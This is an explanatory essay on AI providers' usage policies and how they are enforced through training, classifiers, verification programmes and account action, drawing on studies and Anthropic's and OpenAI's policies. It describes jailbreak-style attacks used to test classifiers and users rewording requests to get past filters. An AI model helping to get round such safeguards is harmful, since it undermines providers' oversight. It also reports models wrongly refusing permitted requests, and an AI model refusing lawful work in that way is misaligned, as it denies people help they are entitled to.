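# Terms of service as the rules that decide what an AI system will do

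## What a usage policy is and how it governs a model

Anyone who uses ChatGPT, Claude or a similar AI service has accepted the company's terms of service, a contract that covers payment, liability and much else. One part of it, the usage policy (many companies call it an "acceptable use policy"), lists the uses that the company forbids or restricts, such as harassment, fraud and writing malware. Websites, employers and schools had such policies long before chatbots existed. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, finds one of the closest parallels in public libraries' rules for 3D printers, which forbid patrons to print ghost guns, sex toys and swastikas. A librarian has to catch a patron breaking those rules, whereas the provider, the company that develops an AI model and offers it to others, can train the model to decline forbidden requests.

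Many people use a model only through another firm's product, such as a shop's customer-service chat. The operator is the firm that builds such a product on a provider's model and sets the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers individuals who use its apps, businesses that build on its models, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and the end users of all their products. It may therefore apply to a shopper who has never heard of Anthropic.

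Besides the contract, the largest providers publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how the model should act. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec describes the model, while the usage policies set out what the company expects of people. It also says the Spec is mainly for human readers, although it trains and tests its models against the text. Anthropic wrote its constitution "primarily for Claude", as The Decoder reported, and uses it to create synthetic training data.

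### One request, three documents

Suppose a user gives ChatGPT a stranger's name and asks for that person's home address.

The terms of service bind the user contractually and are general. OpenAI's terms prohibit using the service in ways that violate other people's rights, so whether a request involving an address complies depends largely on what the user intends to do with the address.

The usage policy is also written for the user, but it is more specific. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits attempts to compromise the privacy of others, including attempts to collect or distribute private information without authorization. Anthropic forbids users from soliciting "non-public contact details" without permission and, in a separate clause, from compiling dossiers on people or unmasking anonymous ones in order to harass or harm them. Whether our user breaks these rules depends on facts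 outside the conversation. An address in a public register is arguably not "non-public", and a process server, who delivers court papers for a living, has a lawful reason to want it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the model must refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, whatever the user's reason, even if the details can be found on the web. The model may give out a mayor's office telephone number but not her personal one. If a user wants the home addresses of a company's employees to propose a business partnership, the model should decline to provide them and suggest another way to make contact. But if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names and telephone numbers as a spreadsheet, the model should comply, because the user already has the information. OpenAI based the rule on the kind of information and its source because the model can see these but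 rarely knows a user's intent or situation.

The documents can therefore lead to different results. The process server may be refused without having broken any clause of the contract. Someone who uploads a stolen directory has very likely broken the contract but will still get the spreadsheet, because OpenAI tells the model to assume that users have the right to share what they upload. OpenAI's stated reason is that the terms of service already forbid violating other people's rights.

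These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes they describe mainly concern teenagers, false premises and candour about the model's limits. The notes mention no change to the privacy rule.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies less on fixed rules and describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. In a notice on how it trains its models, Anthropic lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values that Claude may need to weigh. Under this approach, a good reason for wanting someone's address could count in favour of the request, but a user would find it harder to predict the outcome.

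### Where a rule takes effect

A provider can give force to a rule in four places.

1. Training. The provider can remove unwanted material from the data and then train the model to turn certain requests down. OpenAI did both with GPT-4, as Klyman notes: it reduced the erotic content in the data and fine-tuned the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.
2. The operator's instructions. The operator writes these into its product, and they outrank what the user types. OpenAI lets operators change many of the model's defaults but not the rules at its two highest levels of authority, "root" and "system", and the privacy rule is a root rule.
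3. A classifier. This is a separate model that scores requests or answers and flags or blocks those above a set threshold, and turning a clause into one takes a good deal of work. Anthropic tells users that running into a block does not by itself mean that they have violated the policy.
4. Action against the account. Anthropic may warn users, slow down or limit their access, or suspend or end it. OpenAI also withdraws access, and lets users appeal.

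Providers can hardly enforce some rules except by monitoring accounts. OpenAI explains that spam and scams are hard to stop through the model's behaviour because the wrong lies in how someone later uses the text. A single sales letter looks harmless, and the provider can tell that it is the ten-thousandth only by looking at the whole account. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the provider's servers, the provider has no account to close and cannot keep a classifier in place. The model retains its original training, but users can undo part of that by training it further.

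The public sees little of how developers enforce their usage policies. Of 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten disclosed some outline of how they enforced their policies, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. These figures date from 2024, when a long list of prohibitions was not evidence that anyone enforced them.

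### The first systematic count

Klyman's survey was the first systematic count of what providers forbid. He started from an existing list of developers of foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many purposes. For each developer, he checked the terms of service, then the licence of its best-known model, then any separate document that either made binding, stopping when he found suitable restrictions. This gave him 30 policies as they stood in April 2024. Of the 30 developers, 19 were based in the United States and 12 released their main model's weights openly. Dozens of other developers had no usage policy for their models. xAI, for example, released Grok-1 under a standard open-source licence.

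He then read the policies line by line, twice. On the first pass he listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, 127 in all. On the second he marked which of these each policy named, counting a match only where the wording was nearly identical.

| Subject of the restriction | Policies that named it, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 |
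| Privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |
| Content that promotes eating disorders | 4 |

The lists varied in both length and content. Anthropic named 69 prohibited uses, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi six. Only about a third of the 127 restrictions concerned content that might be illegal, and the developers chose the rest themselves. All nine developers that barred political content were smaller companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

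More policies named misinformation than named child sexual abuse material, and Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The figures only weakly support that, because a policy can prohibit content without naming it. All 30 policies forbade illegal content, so the nine that did not mention child sexual abuse material still prohibited it wherever it is illegal, which is nearly everywhere. Developers have more need to ban misinformation explicitly, since most of it is lawful and a general clause against illegal content would miss it.

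Usage policies change quickly. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 entries since February 2021, the earliest of which clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. At that time, developers had to submit their applications for review. OpenAI dropped the last of that requirement in November 2022 and relied on monitoring from then on.

Current usage policies allow, with conditions, many uses that older policies banned outright. For example, OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on November 20, 2026, allows tools that give people tailored advice of the kind that requires a licence, such as medical advice, provided that a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy contains prohibitions for everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain products such as consumer chatbots. Medical and legal advice fall under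 the high-risk requirements, so a qualified person must review the advice and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it.

The two companies' policies on politics have diverged. OpenAI still prohibits campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic, which Klyman counted among the nine, now prohibits deception, such as fake personas, hidden sponsors and false information about voting, but has no clause against campaigning itself.

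Military use has gone from prohibited to negotiable. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. Its current policy forbids national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions by contract to the public mission and legal powers of certain government customers, so someone who reads only the public list cannot know what those customers are allowed to do.

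OpenAI has also written much more about customers who use its models to train substitutes for them. In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the company describes the added text as a clarification of existing restrictions.

### Four kinds of conflict

Most of what a provider forbids is also illegal or plainly harmful, and few people object to those rules. Problems arise when the provider's policy, a country's law and a user's wishes conflict, which happens in four ways.

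A usage policy can forbid what the law permits. Anthropic bans sexually explicit content, including erotic chats, although adults in many countries can legally write and read it. OpenAI bans political campaigning, which democracies allow and depend on.

A policy can also permit what the law forbids. In 2024 Meta and Mistral barred sexual content only if it involved prostitution or sexual violence. Neither specifically banned ordinary pornography, which some countries outlaw. On paper, the general clause against illegal use closes this gap, but it relies on the user to know the law. A model or a classifier can enforce a statute only after somebody has worked out what the statute means for the model's answers.

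A usage policy can also forbid what a state demands. Anthropic does not let anyone use its products to identify content to censor on behalf of a government organization, or to track people without their consent. A ministry or police force may have the legal power to do both, and may see no reason why a supplier's contract should stop it.

One country's law may require what another's forbids. Chinese regulatory guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including "subverting state power". Another country's legislature could forbid providers to filter answers by political viewpoint. OpenAI instructs its models to follow the law that applies where they are deployed, and to tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. Providers can also use geoblocking, which switches a function off for users in certain countries. Neither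 approach helps much when two countries claim authority over the same answer to the same person.

In these conflicts, the user stands to lose a legitimate interest, which is a lawful purpose that the person can reasonably expect the service to support. Writing a novel is lawful, for example, but it isn't a legitimate interest when using a bank's customer-service bot, because nobody can reasonably expect the bot to help with it.

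A chatbot's usage policy matters to a charity that works with drug users when it asks the chatbot how to make a leaflet on safer use clearer. In 2024, several developers prohibited content about illicit substances in terms that Klyman considered broad enough to cover such work as well as drug dealing. Anthropic's current clause covers only the illegal production, purchase, sale and distribution of drugs, so its wording allows the leaflet. Usage policies also matter to a robotics company that uses a language model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses that posed a risk of death or bodily harm, including the operation of "heavy machinery", but did not define that term, so the company could not have told from the text whether its robot counted.

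## From a written rule to a blocked answer: Anthropic's 2026 Usage Policy

The robotics company that could not tell whether Meta counted its robot as "heavy machinery" would get a clearer answer from Anthropic. Anthropic's Usage Policy, in the version effective November 12, 2026, lists six kinds of "High-risk Physical Actions". One is steering a mobile robot where people may be present, and another is moving arms, presses or doors that could strike or crush someone. If the hardware acts on Claude's output without a person's approval, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as top speed and force. The policy exempts household devices whose worst failure is an inconvenience and code that a qualified person reviews before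 it runs on the machine.

All three tiers of the policy can apply to a single employer. The bans that apply to everyone forbid it from using Claude to track a worker's communications without consent. The high-risk requirements allow it to have Claude rank job applicants, but only with the same qualified review and disclosure required for medical advice. If it puts a Claude chatbot on its careers page, the product guidelines require the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI.

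### What changed in November 2026

Anthropic's October 8 announcement, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), describes most of the changes as clarifications. Even these can matter to a business, because clients and in-house lawyers can now hold it to rules that the text used to leave implicit, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of the policy since September 2023. The latest has 15 sections of bans, one more than the previous version.

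Anthropic has loosened its rules on political campaigns twice. In June 2024 it did not let users promote a candidate, party or issue, or lobby officials. In September 2025 it narrowed the bans to deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters. The 2026 policy drops the ban on targeting voters, which Rijo quotes as a rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign may now have Claude write a different letter to every voter on its list, as long as the letters are true and do not hide who is paying for them. The campaign still has to be careful about how it gets its facts about voters. The surveillance section forbids tracking a person's online activities or associations without consent, and the policy does not define when personalising a letter becomes tracking the person who receives it.

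The new section on deceptive campaigns mostly brings together rules that were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. The rules apply equally to a company that buys fake reviews and a government that invents a newspaper. One clause forbids the fairly recent practice of setting up a network of sites that pose as independent so that search engines and AI systems will repeat their claims.

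The surveillance section now expressly covers analysing previously collected data as well as live tracking, and it applies to people who build tools for either. Cornelißen concludes that a feature for analysing individual employees' messages needs consent or another legal basis, which the vendor must be able to defend both to Anthropic and under European data protection law. The clause mentions only consent, so another legal basis might satisfy a regulator but not Anthropic. Anthropic bars police and courts from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence, but allows them to use it for legal research.

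Anthropic has also made the high-risk tier more specific. It removed automatically generated news from the list, as Rijo notes, so it no longer requires publishers to have a person review each article. For the 11 areas now on the list, Anthropic explains when the requirements apply. No conditions apply when Claude explains how a disease works, but a qualified person must review its reading of a patient's test results before the patient relies on it. Where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review an offer to pay half of it.

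The change that drew the most headlines, and will affect the fewest people, is a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that the company means extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing. Claude enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, which Anthropic first let two of its models do in August 2025 as part of its work on whether models might have welfare. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users for this. However, the policy's general enforcement paragraph applies to every clause and includes suspension.

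### How the policy treats local law

Anthropic tells users not to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". This makes every law that binds a user a term of the contract, including laws that Anthropic would probably never have written. Suppose a journalist lives in a country where insulting the king is a crime. If she uses Claude to draft an article that insults him, she breaks Anthropic's policy as well as the law. Anthropic may then act against her account, but the policy does not require it to.

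The government of the same country may not use Claude to find her article, because the policy prohibits identifying content for a government to censor. That clause has had the same wording since at least June 2024. The policy is less clear about a social media company that must remove such articles by law. It allows content moderation, but not for a purpose that the surveillance and censorship section prohibits. A platform that applies its own rules can probably use Claude for this, but one that works through a ministry's list looks much more like a censor acting for the government. The platform can still comply with the law by using another tool.

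In the high-risk tier, Anthropic sets a minimum standard and defers to local law wherever that law conflicts with the standard or adds to it. A bank that uses Claude to assess loans must tell applicants that AI was involved, but it doesn't have to name the model unless local law requires it. Anthropic also relies on local law to determine who is qualified, so a reviewer needs a licence only where the law requires one for that work. The same review of a tax return could therefore meet Anthropic's requirements in one country but not in another.

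Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a minor "regardless of jurisdiction", even where the law sets a lower age for adulthood or sexual consent. Because it bans sexually explicit content for all users, the definition matters most for what it reports to the authorities. It reports child sexual abuse material, activity that helps to produce or spread it, and cases in which a child may be at imminent risk.

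A model can apply a fixed age limit far more easily than a clause covering "any other applicable laws". It often does not know which country a user is in, and the user's government may disagree with the courts about what a statute means. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse to help with well-known crimes, but for other illegal uses, the clause mainly gives the company grounds to act against an account later.

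### Turning a clause into examples

Anthropic's election rules forbid content "designed to suppress voter turnout" through deception or intimidation. Whether a message breaks this rule depends on the writer's intent and on whether the message is true, but software has only the text to work from. Before software can apply the rule, someone has to restate it as an enforcement target, a version that can be used to train a system, test it or block content.

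The work usually begins with examples. Suppose a user asks for a text message telling voters in one district that polling has moved to Wednesday. If polling has not moved, the request plainly violates the clause. But an election official whose polling station has flooded might need the same message to inform voters. Someone who trains poll workers might want ten such messages as samples, and a reporter might paste one in and ask whether it is true. The clause prohibits only the first of these requests. To write the examples, Anthropic's staff would have to decide what the model should do when it cannot tell whether the user is an election official or someone trying to mislead voters. The model might ask for the official notice, or write the message with a line telling voters to check with the election office.

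The restatement can differ from the original. In a help article from December 2025, Anthropic gave examples of its surveillance rules for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One example forbids tracking people's online activities "without notification or consent". An employer could take this to mean that notifying staff is enough. The policy's clause on tracking requires consent, both in the June 2024 version and in the current one. A classifier trained on the example would let through some monitoring that the clause forbids.

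### Training a model on the rules

A provider can then train the model on these examples, pairing the forger's request with a refusal and the reporter's with a helpful answer. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that uses the text of the rules more directly. OpenAI applied it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

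1. The researchers gave a model a prompt together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policies. The model reasoned about the policy and then answered.
2. A second model, which also had the policy, graded the results, and the researchers kept the good ones.
3. They removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on what was left, namely the prompt, the reasoning that referred to the policy, and the answer. The model thus learned to recall the rules without having them in front of it.
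4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a grading model with access to the policy rewarded answers that complied with it.

The method does not need people to write or label the answers, and a model that has learned the reasons behind a rule may cope better with a request unlike any of the examples. Its drawback is that the model has to be updated separately when the rules change. Anthropic could edit the contract in an afternoon when it dropped its ban on personalised campaigning, but a model that had learned the old rule would keep refusing until someone retrained it or overrode the rule in its instructions.

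Two studies from 2025 tested how closely models follow their developers' written specifications. For *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers. They split the published specifications into more than 100 statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and had models judge the answers. They set a deliberately low standard, that a model should at least satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own model is the judge. Even so, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent.

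In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues from Anthropic, the AI company Thinking Machines and elsewhere looked for faults in model specifications. They used a list of 3,307 values to generate more than 300,000 requests, each setting two legitimate values against each other, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. They put the requests to 12 leading models and scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all violate OpenAI's specification where they disagreed sharply with one another. The researchers traced many of these cases to principles that contradict each other or leave too much open to interpretation.

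Models did the judging in both studies, and in the second they agreed only moderately about what counted as a violation. Some of the measured failures are therefore disagreements about what the text means, which are also a problem for anyone trying to enforce it. A usage policy would be even harder to test this way, because the forger and the election official can send identical requests, and no judge could tell from the conversation alone which of them had broken the rule.

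### Classifiers and their thresholds

A trained model sometimes gets a case wrong, and users can sometimes get around its refusals, so providers add classifiers. To enforce its election rules, Anthropic uses automated classifiers to detect possible violations and a threat intelligence team to investigate coordinated abuse.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers built such a classifier for another part of the policy, the ban on chemical weapons. They began with a short document listing kinds of content to allow, such as a recipe for mustard, and kinds to block, such as a recipe for mustard gas. They had Claude write large numbers of requests and answers of each kind, then translated them into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They used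 this material to train one classifier to read what users type and another to read the answer as the model writes it. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also blocked some innocent conversations, raising refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Someone also has to choose the classifier's threshold. Suppose a classifier for the voting clause scores the forger's message 0.80, the poll-worker trainer's specimens 0.75 and the official's notice 0.70. A threshold of 0.9 would let all three through, and 0.6 would block all three. A threshold of 0.78 would block only the forger's message, until a more careful forger wrote one that scored 0.65. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many officials they are willing to block in order to stop one forger. Anthropic's lawyers can write "deception"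 into the policy without making that decision, and the policy does not disclose what was decided.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that receive a written policy together with the content each time they run. They reason about whether the content breaks the policy, then give a verdict with an explanation. An ordinary classifier instead learns the boundary from labelled examples, without being given the rule. A forum for gun collectors and a children's game can use the same model with different policies, and either can change a rule by editing a paragraph. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. For its own products, it first runs small, fast classifiers to choose which content to assess with the slower method.

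### Why most flags can be wrong

Election abuse is rare, which makes it hard to police. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, and requests that violated the election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. In a sample of that size, 0.002% is only about five conversations, so allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. The count also leaves out any violations the analysis missed.

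If the 0.002% figure is correct, ten million conversations would contain 200 violations. Suppose a very good classifier catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. These error rates are assumptions for this example, not Anthropic's figures. The classifier would catch 198 of the violations, but it would also flag about 10,000 of the other 9,999,800 conversations. About 98% of its roughly 10,200 flags would be wrong.

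The share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of conversations that violate the rule, *d* is the share of violations that the classifier detects, and *f* is the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, this share depends almost entirely on *f*. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add two correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 50,000 innocent conversations.

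The assumed false positive rate of 0.1% is realistic for a good system. It falls between the 0.38 percentage points that Sharma and colleagues measured for their first chemical weapons classifiers and the 0.05% that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported for a later version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Even at 0.05%, about 96% of the flags in the example would be wrong.

The proportion improves when violations are more common in the conversations the classifier reads. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. Anthropic says misuse remained rare, but if violations had risen tenfold too, the classifier would have had more to find. A provider can improve the proportion much more by first selecting the conversations about elections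 and screening only those.

| Conversations screened, out of 10 million | Violations | Caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with violations at 0.002% | 200 | 198 | about 10,000 | 98% |
| All, with violations at 0.02% | 2,000 | 1,980 | about 10,000 | 83% |
| Only the 51,000 about elections | 200 | 198 | about 51 | 20% |

The last row is optimistic because it rests on the assumptions that the first filter misses no violations and that the classifier is as accurate on election conversations as on all others. In practice, the classifier would easily clear a question about sourdough, and most of its mistakes would occur on messages about polling places. Screening in stages still helps a great deal, and Cunningham and colleagues built their later system this way, with a check that takes little computation on all traffic and a more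 intensive one on whatever looks suspicious.

### From a flag to a ban

The effect of a wrong flag depends on what the provider does with it. If the system only blocks the answer, one innocent user in a thousand gets an unexplained refusal. If people review each flag before anything else happens, most users never notice, but at two minutes each, the 10,200 flags in the example would take staff about 340 hours. If the system suspends accounts automatically, thousands of people lose access for asking about an election, and they may depend on the tool for work.

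Anthropic's Safeguards Team runs the detection and monitoring, and the new policy gives it more room to act. Rijo compares the old and new texts and shows that, until November, Anthropic reserved the right to restrict users if it learned that they had violated the policy. Now it only has to "suspect that you may have violated" it. Anthropic also added warnings and limits to the list of possible penalties, so it can respond mildly to a weak suspicion. Read literally, though, the new wording would let Anthropic suspend an account over a single flag, even one as unreliable as those in the example.

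Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This is not a count of Usage Policy violations, because Anthropic also acts against users who break its terms of service or its rules on supported countries. Nor is the total alone enough to tell how many of the bans were mistakes.

The other change concerns what a block implies about the user. The old policy, as quoted by Rijo, let Anthropic block or modify outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", which implied that a blocked user had done something wrong. In the new policy, Anthropic expressly rejects that implication, and so accepts that its classifiers enforce a somewhat different rule from the one it wrote. The classifiers stop some requests that the policy allows, particularly in fields such as security research and biology, where the same knowledge can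 protect or harm. Anthropic lets some vetted customers in those fields apply for looser filters. The classifiers also miss violations that no single conversation reveals, such as an employer's failure to tell job applicants that Claude ranked them.

The obvious response to a block on a lawful request is to rephrase it and try again, but that may break a separate rule. Anthropic forbids users to "intentionally bypass or interfere with" its guardrails without prior authorization. Its examples, such as jailbreaking the model to produce harmful output, involve people with worse intentions, but the clause makes no exception for a guardrail that was wrong to block the request. The poll-worker trainer may therefore commit her first violation by rewording her request until the classifier lets it through.

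## Lawful uses that providers forbid or block

Both the law and Anthropic's policy allowed the poll-worker trainer's request, but a classifier blocked it by mistake. In other cases, companies block lawful requests on purpose. Scholars who study emotions or extremism may find that a provider bans their methods, and an adult who wants help with a sex scene will get different answers from different companies' chatbots.

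### Five sets of terms compared

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, the most comprehensive of the five, and looked for each one in the other companies' documents. They added any clauses that only the other companies had, then sorted the full list under 15 headings and recorded which companies had at least one clause under each.

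| Company | Headings covered, of 15 | Examples of headings with no clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | None |
| OpenAI | 13 | Critical infrastructure; sexually explicit content |
| Google | 10 | Weapons; computer and network systems |
| DeepSeek | 8 | Weapons; misinformation |
| xAI | 7 | Bullying and self-harm content; sexually explicit content |

Anthropic's perfect score is partly due to the method, because the researchers took their headings from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents. The count also measures how many subjects a company mentions, which is only loosely related to how strict it is. Google covers ten headings but has only a few specific clauses under each, and Davidson and colleagues describe its terms as broad, vague and "light touch". They also had trouble finding Google's rules, which are spread over a general policy on generative AI, terms for Gemini's programming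 interface and broader terms for all of Google's programming interfaces.

A provider's terms can also discourage a use that the provider itself advertises. Under OpenAI's service terms, its products were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health and announced that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness.

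### Studies that may break the terms

A criminologist might want a model to read public posts and identify people who may become violent. OpenAI prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Davidson and colleagues think this would rule out work on the online warning signs of terrorism. The criminologist could reply that a threat someone has posted is neither a trait nor a profile, but the policy doesn't define either word, so she would be relying on her own interpretation of it.

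She may also need the approval that OpenAI requires for national security and intelligence uses, and Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. They expected that projects with military or security funding would have to avoid some companies' models. OpenAI has since added law enforcement to the uses that need approval. It has also explained that it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments when granting an exception, and that each exception covers only that partner and that use. A ministry or a large laboratory can negotiate such an exception more easily than a doctoral student can.

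Whether researchers may use a model to study emotions and personality depends on which company provides it. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Davidson and colleagues worry that this ban also covers studies of sentiment in social media posts, a standard method in the social sciences. But the current version of Anthropic's policy exempts analysis that people have agreed to, as well as aggregated or anonymised analysis that serves no prohibited purpose. A psychologist whose participants have signed consent forms can therefore probably use Anthropic's models for this research.

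OpenAI's ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, but OpenAI also bars "evaluation or classification of individuals" by their social behaviour or personal traits. This clause is presumably aimed at social scoring, which OpenAI gives as an example. Read literally, it would also stop a psychologist from having the model rate volunteers for extraversion, even with their consent.

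Experiments that involve deception are harder to fit under either policy. An experimenter who wants to learn whether people trust a human adviser more than a machine may tell half the participants that the chatbot is a person. Ethics committees often approve this kind of deception if the experimenter explains it afterwards, but their approval does not change the contract with the provider. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restrict passing a chatbot off as a human, and Anthropic exempts only clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

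Researchers who test the models themselves have the least freedom. OpenAI allows model evaluation and benchmarking but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and getting around its safeguards. Anthropic permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. A consultant may therefore use Claude to attack a bank's network at the bank's request, but needs Anthropic's permission to attack Claude. There are good reasons for these limits, since criminals could use the jailbreaks that researchers find, but the limits also let the company decide who may test whether its safeguards work.

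Davidson and colleagues studied only the contracts and name interviews with researchers as a next step, so they cannot say how many projects anyone has abandoned or how often a company has acted against a scholar. A request to label a post as happy or angry looks the same whoever sends it, and a model will usually answer, so the clauses probably most affect people who read them, such as careful researchers, ethics committees and funders. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would expressly permit genuine research under ethical oversight, modelled on the academic licences universities already sign for software and datasets.

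### Verification programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI also loosen their safeguards for some of these people after checking their identity and work. These programmes mainly cover dual-use work, in which the same knowledge can help an attacker or a defender, so they don't help the psychologist.

Most programmers do not need Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, anyone can have Claude review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. A security professional may need approval to confirm that a flaw can be exploited, or to test a client's network with the client's permission. The programme now has three levels of access, up from one. Organisations on the enterprise plan or the developer console can apply for any of them, while customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans are eligible only for Defense Access.

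An earlier version of the same help page gave a target of two business days for a decision, but the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. Its author thought the first people admitted had public work tied to a particular organisation, such as published write-ups, conference talks or a security firm with customers. If this one writer's impression of an early group is right, a self-taught tester with no publications would have the most trouble getting in, however honest her purpose.

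Other customers cannot apply because of the terms on which they use Claude. A reply in *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool that offers Claude, said that enterprise teams could join but people on individual plans could not. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. Security firms with confidential clients have good reason to want that arrangement, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in being able to check what customers did with looser safeguards.

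Anthropic (2026) warns in an approval email that access applies only to one organisation's account, not to its employees' personal workspaces. Approval removes blocks only on dual-use work, so ransomware development and mass data theft remain blocked. Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program, with its own eligibility criteria, for customers whose biology work triggers the filters.

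OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to verify more about themselves. The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and two of its tiers are named Blue and Red. An individual needs a suitable paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key for logging in. An organisation must complete an application about itself and its work, and OpenAI warns that gaps or errors may delay the application or lead to its rejection.

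Most users finish the identity check in a few minutes, according to OpenAI guidance quoted in the forum thread *Cyber authentication failure*. Passing it does not guarantee access, and applicants who are refused may never learn why. In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support reply stated that staff could not override a result or give details of the reason, and that the programme did not "support retries or appeals".

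In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing access in July 2026 because a paid plan had lapsed. After paying for a new plan, the user got only a message saying that either the identity check had failed or the account was ineligible, and suggesting they contact support. OpenAI has since apologised for its own error that disrupted some people's access. It asked those affected to apply again but did not promise to restore what they had lost. A few complaints are too little evidence to tell how often verification goes wrong, but they do show that an approved researcher can lose a working tool without having misused it.

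### The adult mode that OpenAI did not release

Novelists cannot get verified as legitimate authors of sex scenes, and for more than a year OpenAI told such writers that a change was coming. In February 2025 it revised its Model Spec, and The Decoder reported plans for a "grown-up mode". Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes the revised text as prohibiting only sexual content involving minors. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the document classed erotica and gore as "sensitive" content, which the model could produce only in appropriate contexts. The model could also transform sensitive text that a user supplied, so a novelist could expect help translating a sex scene she had written but could not count on getting a new one.

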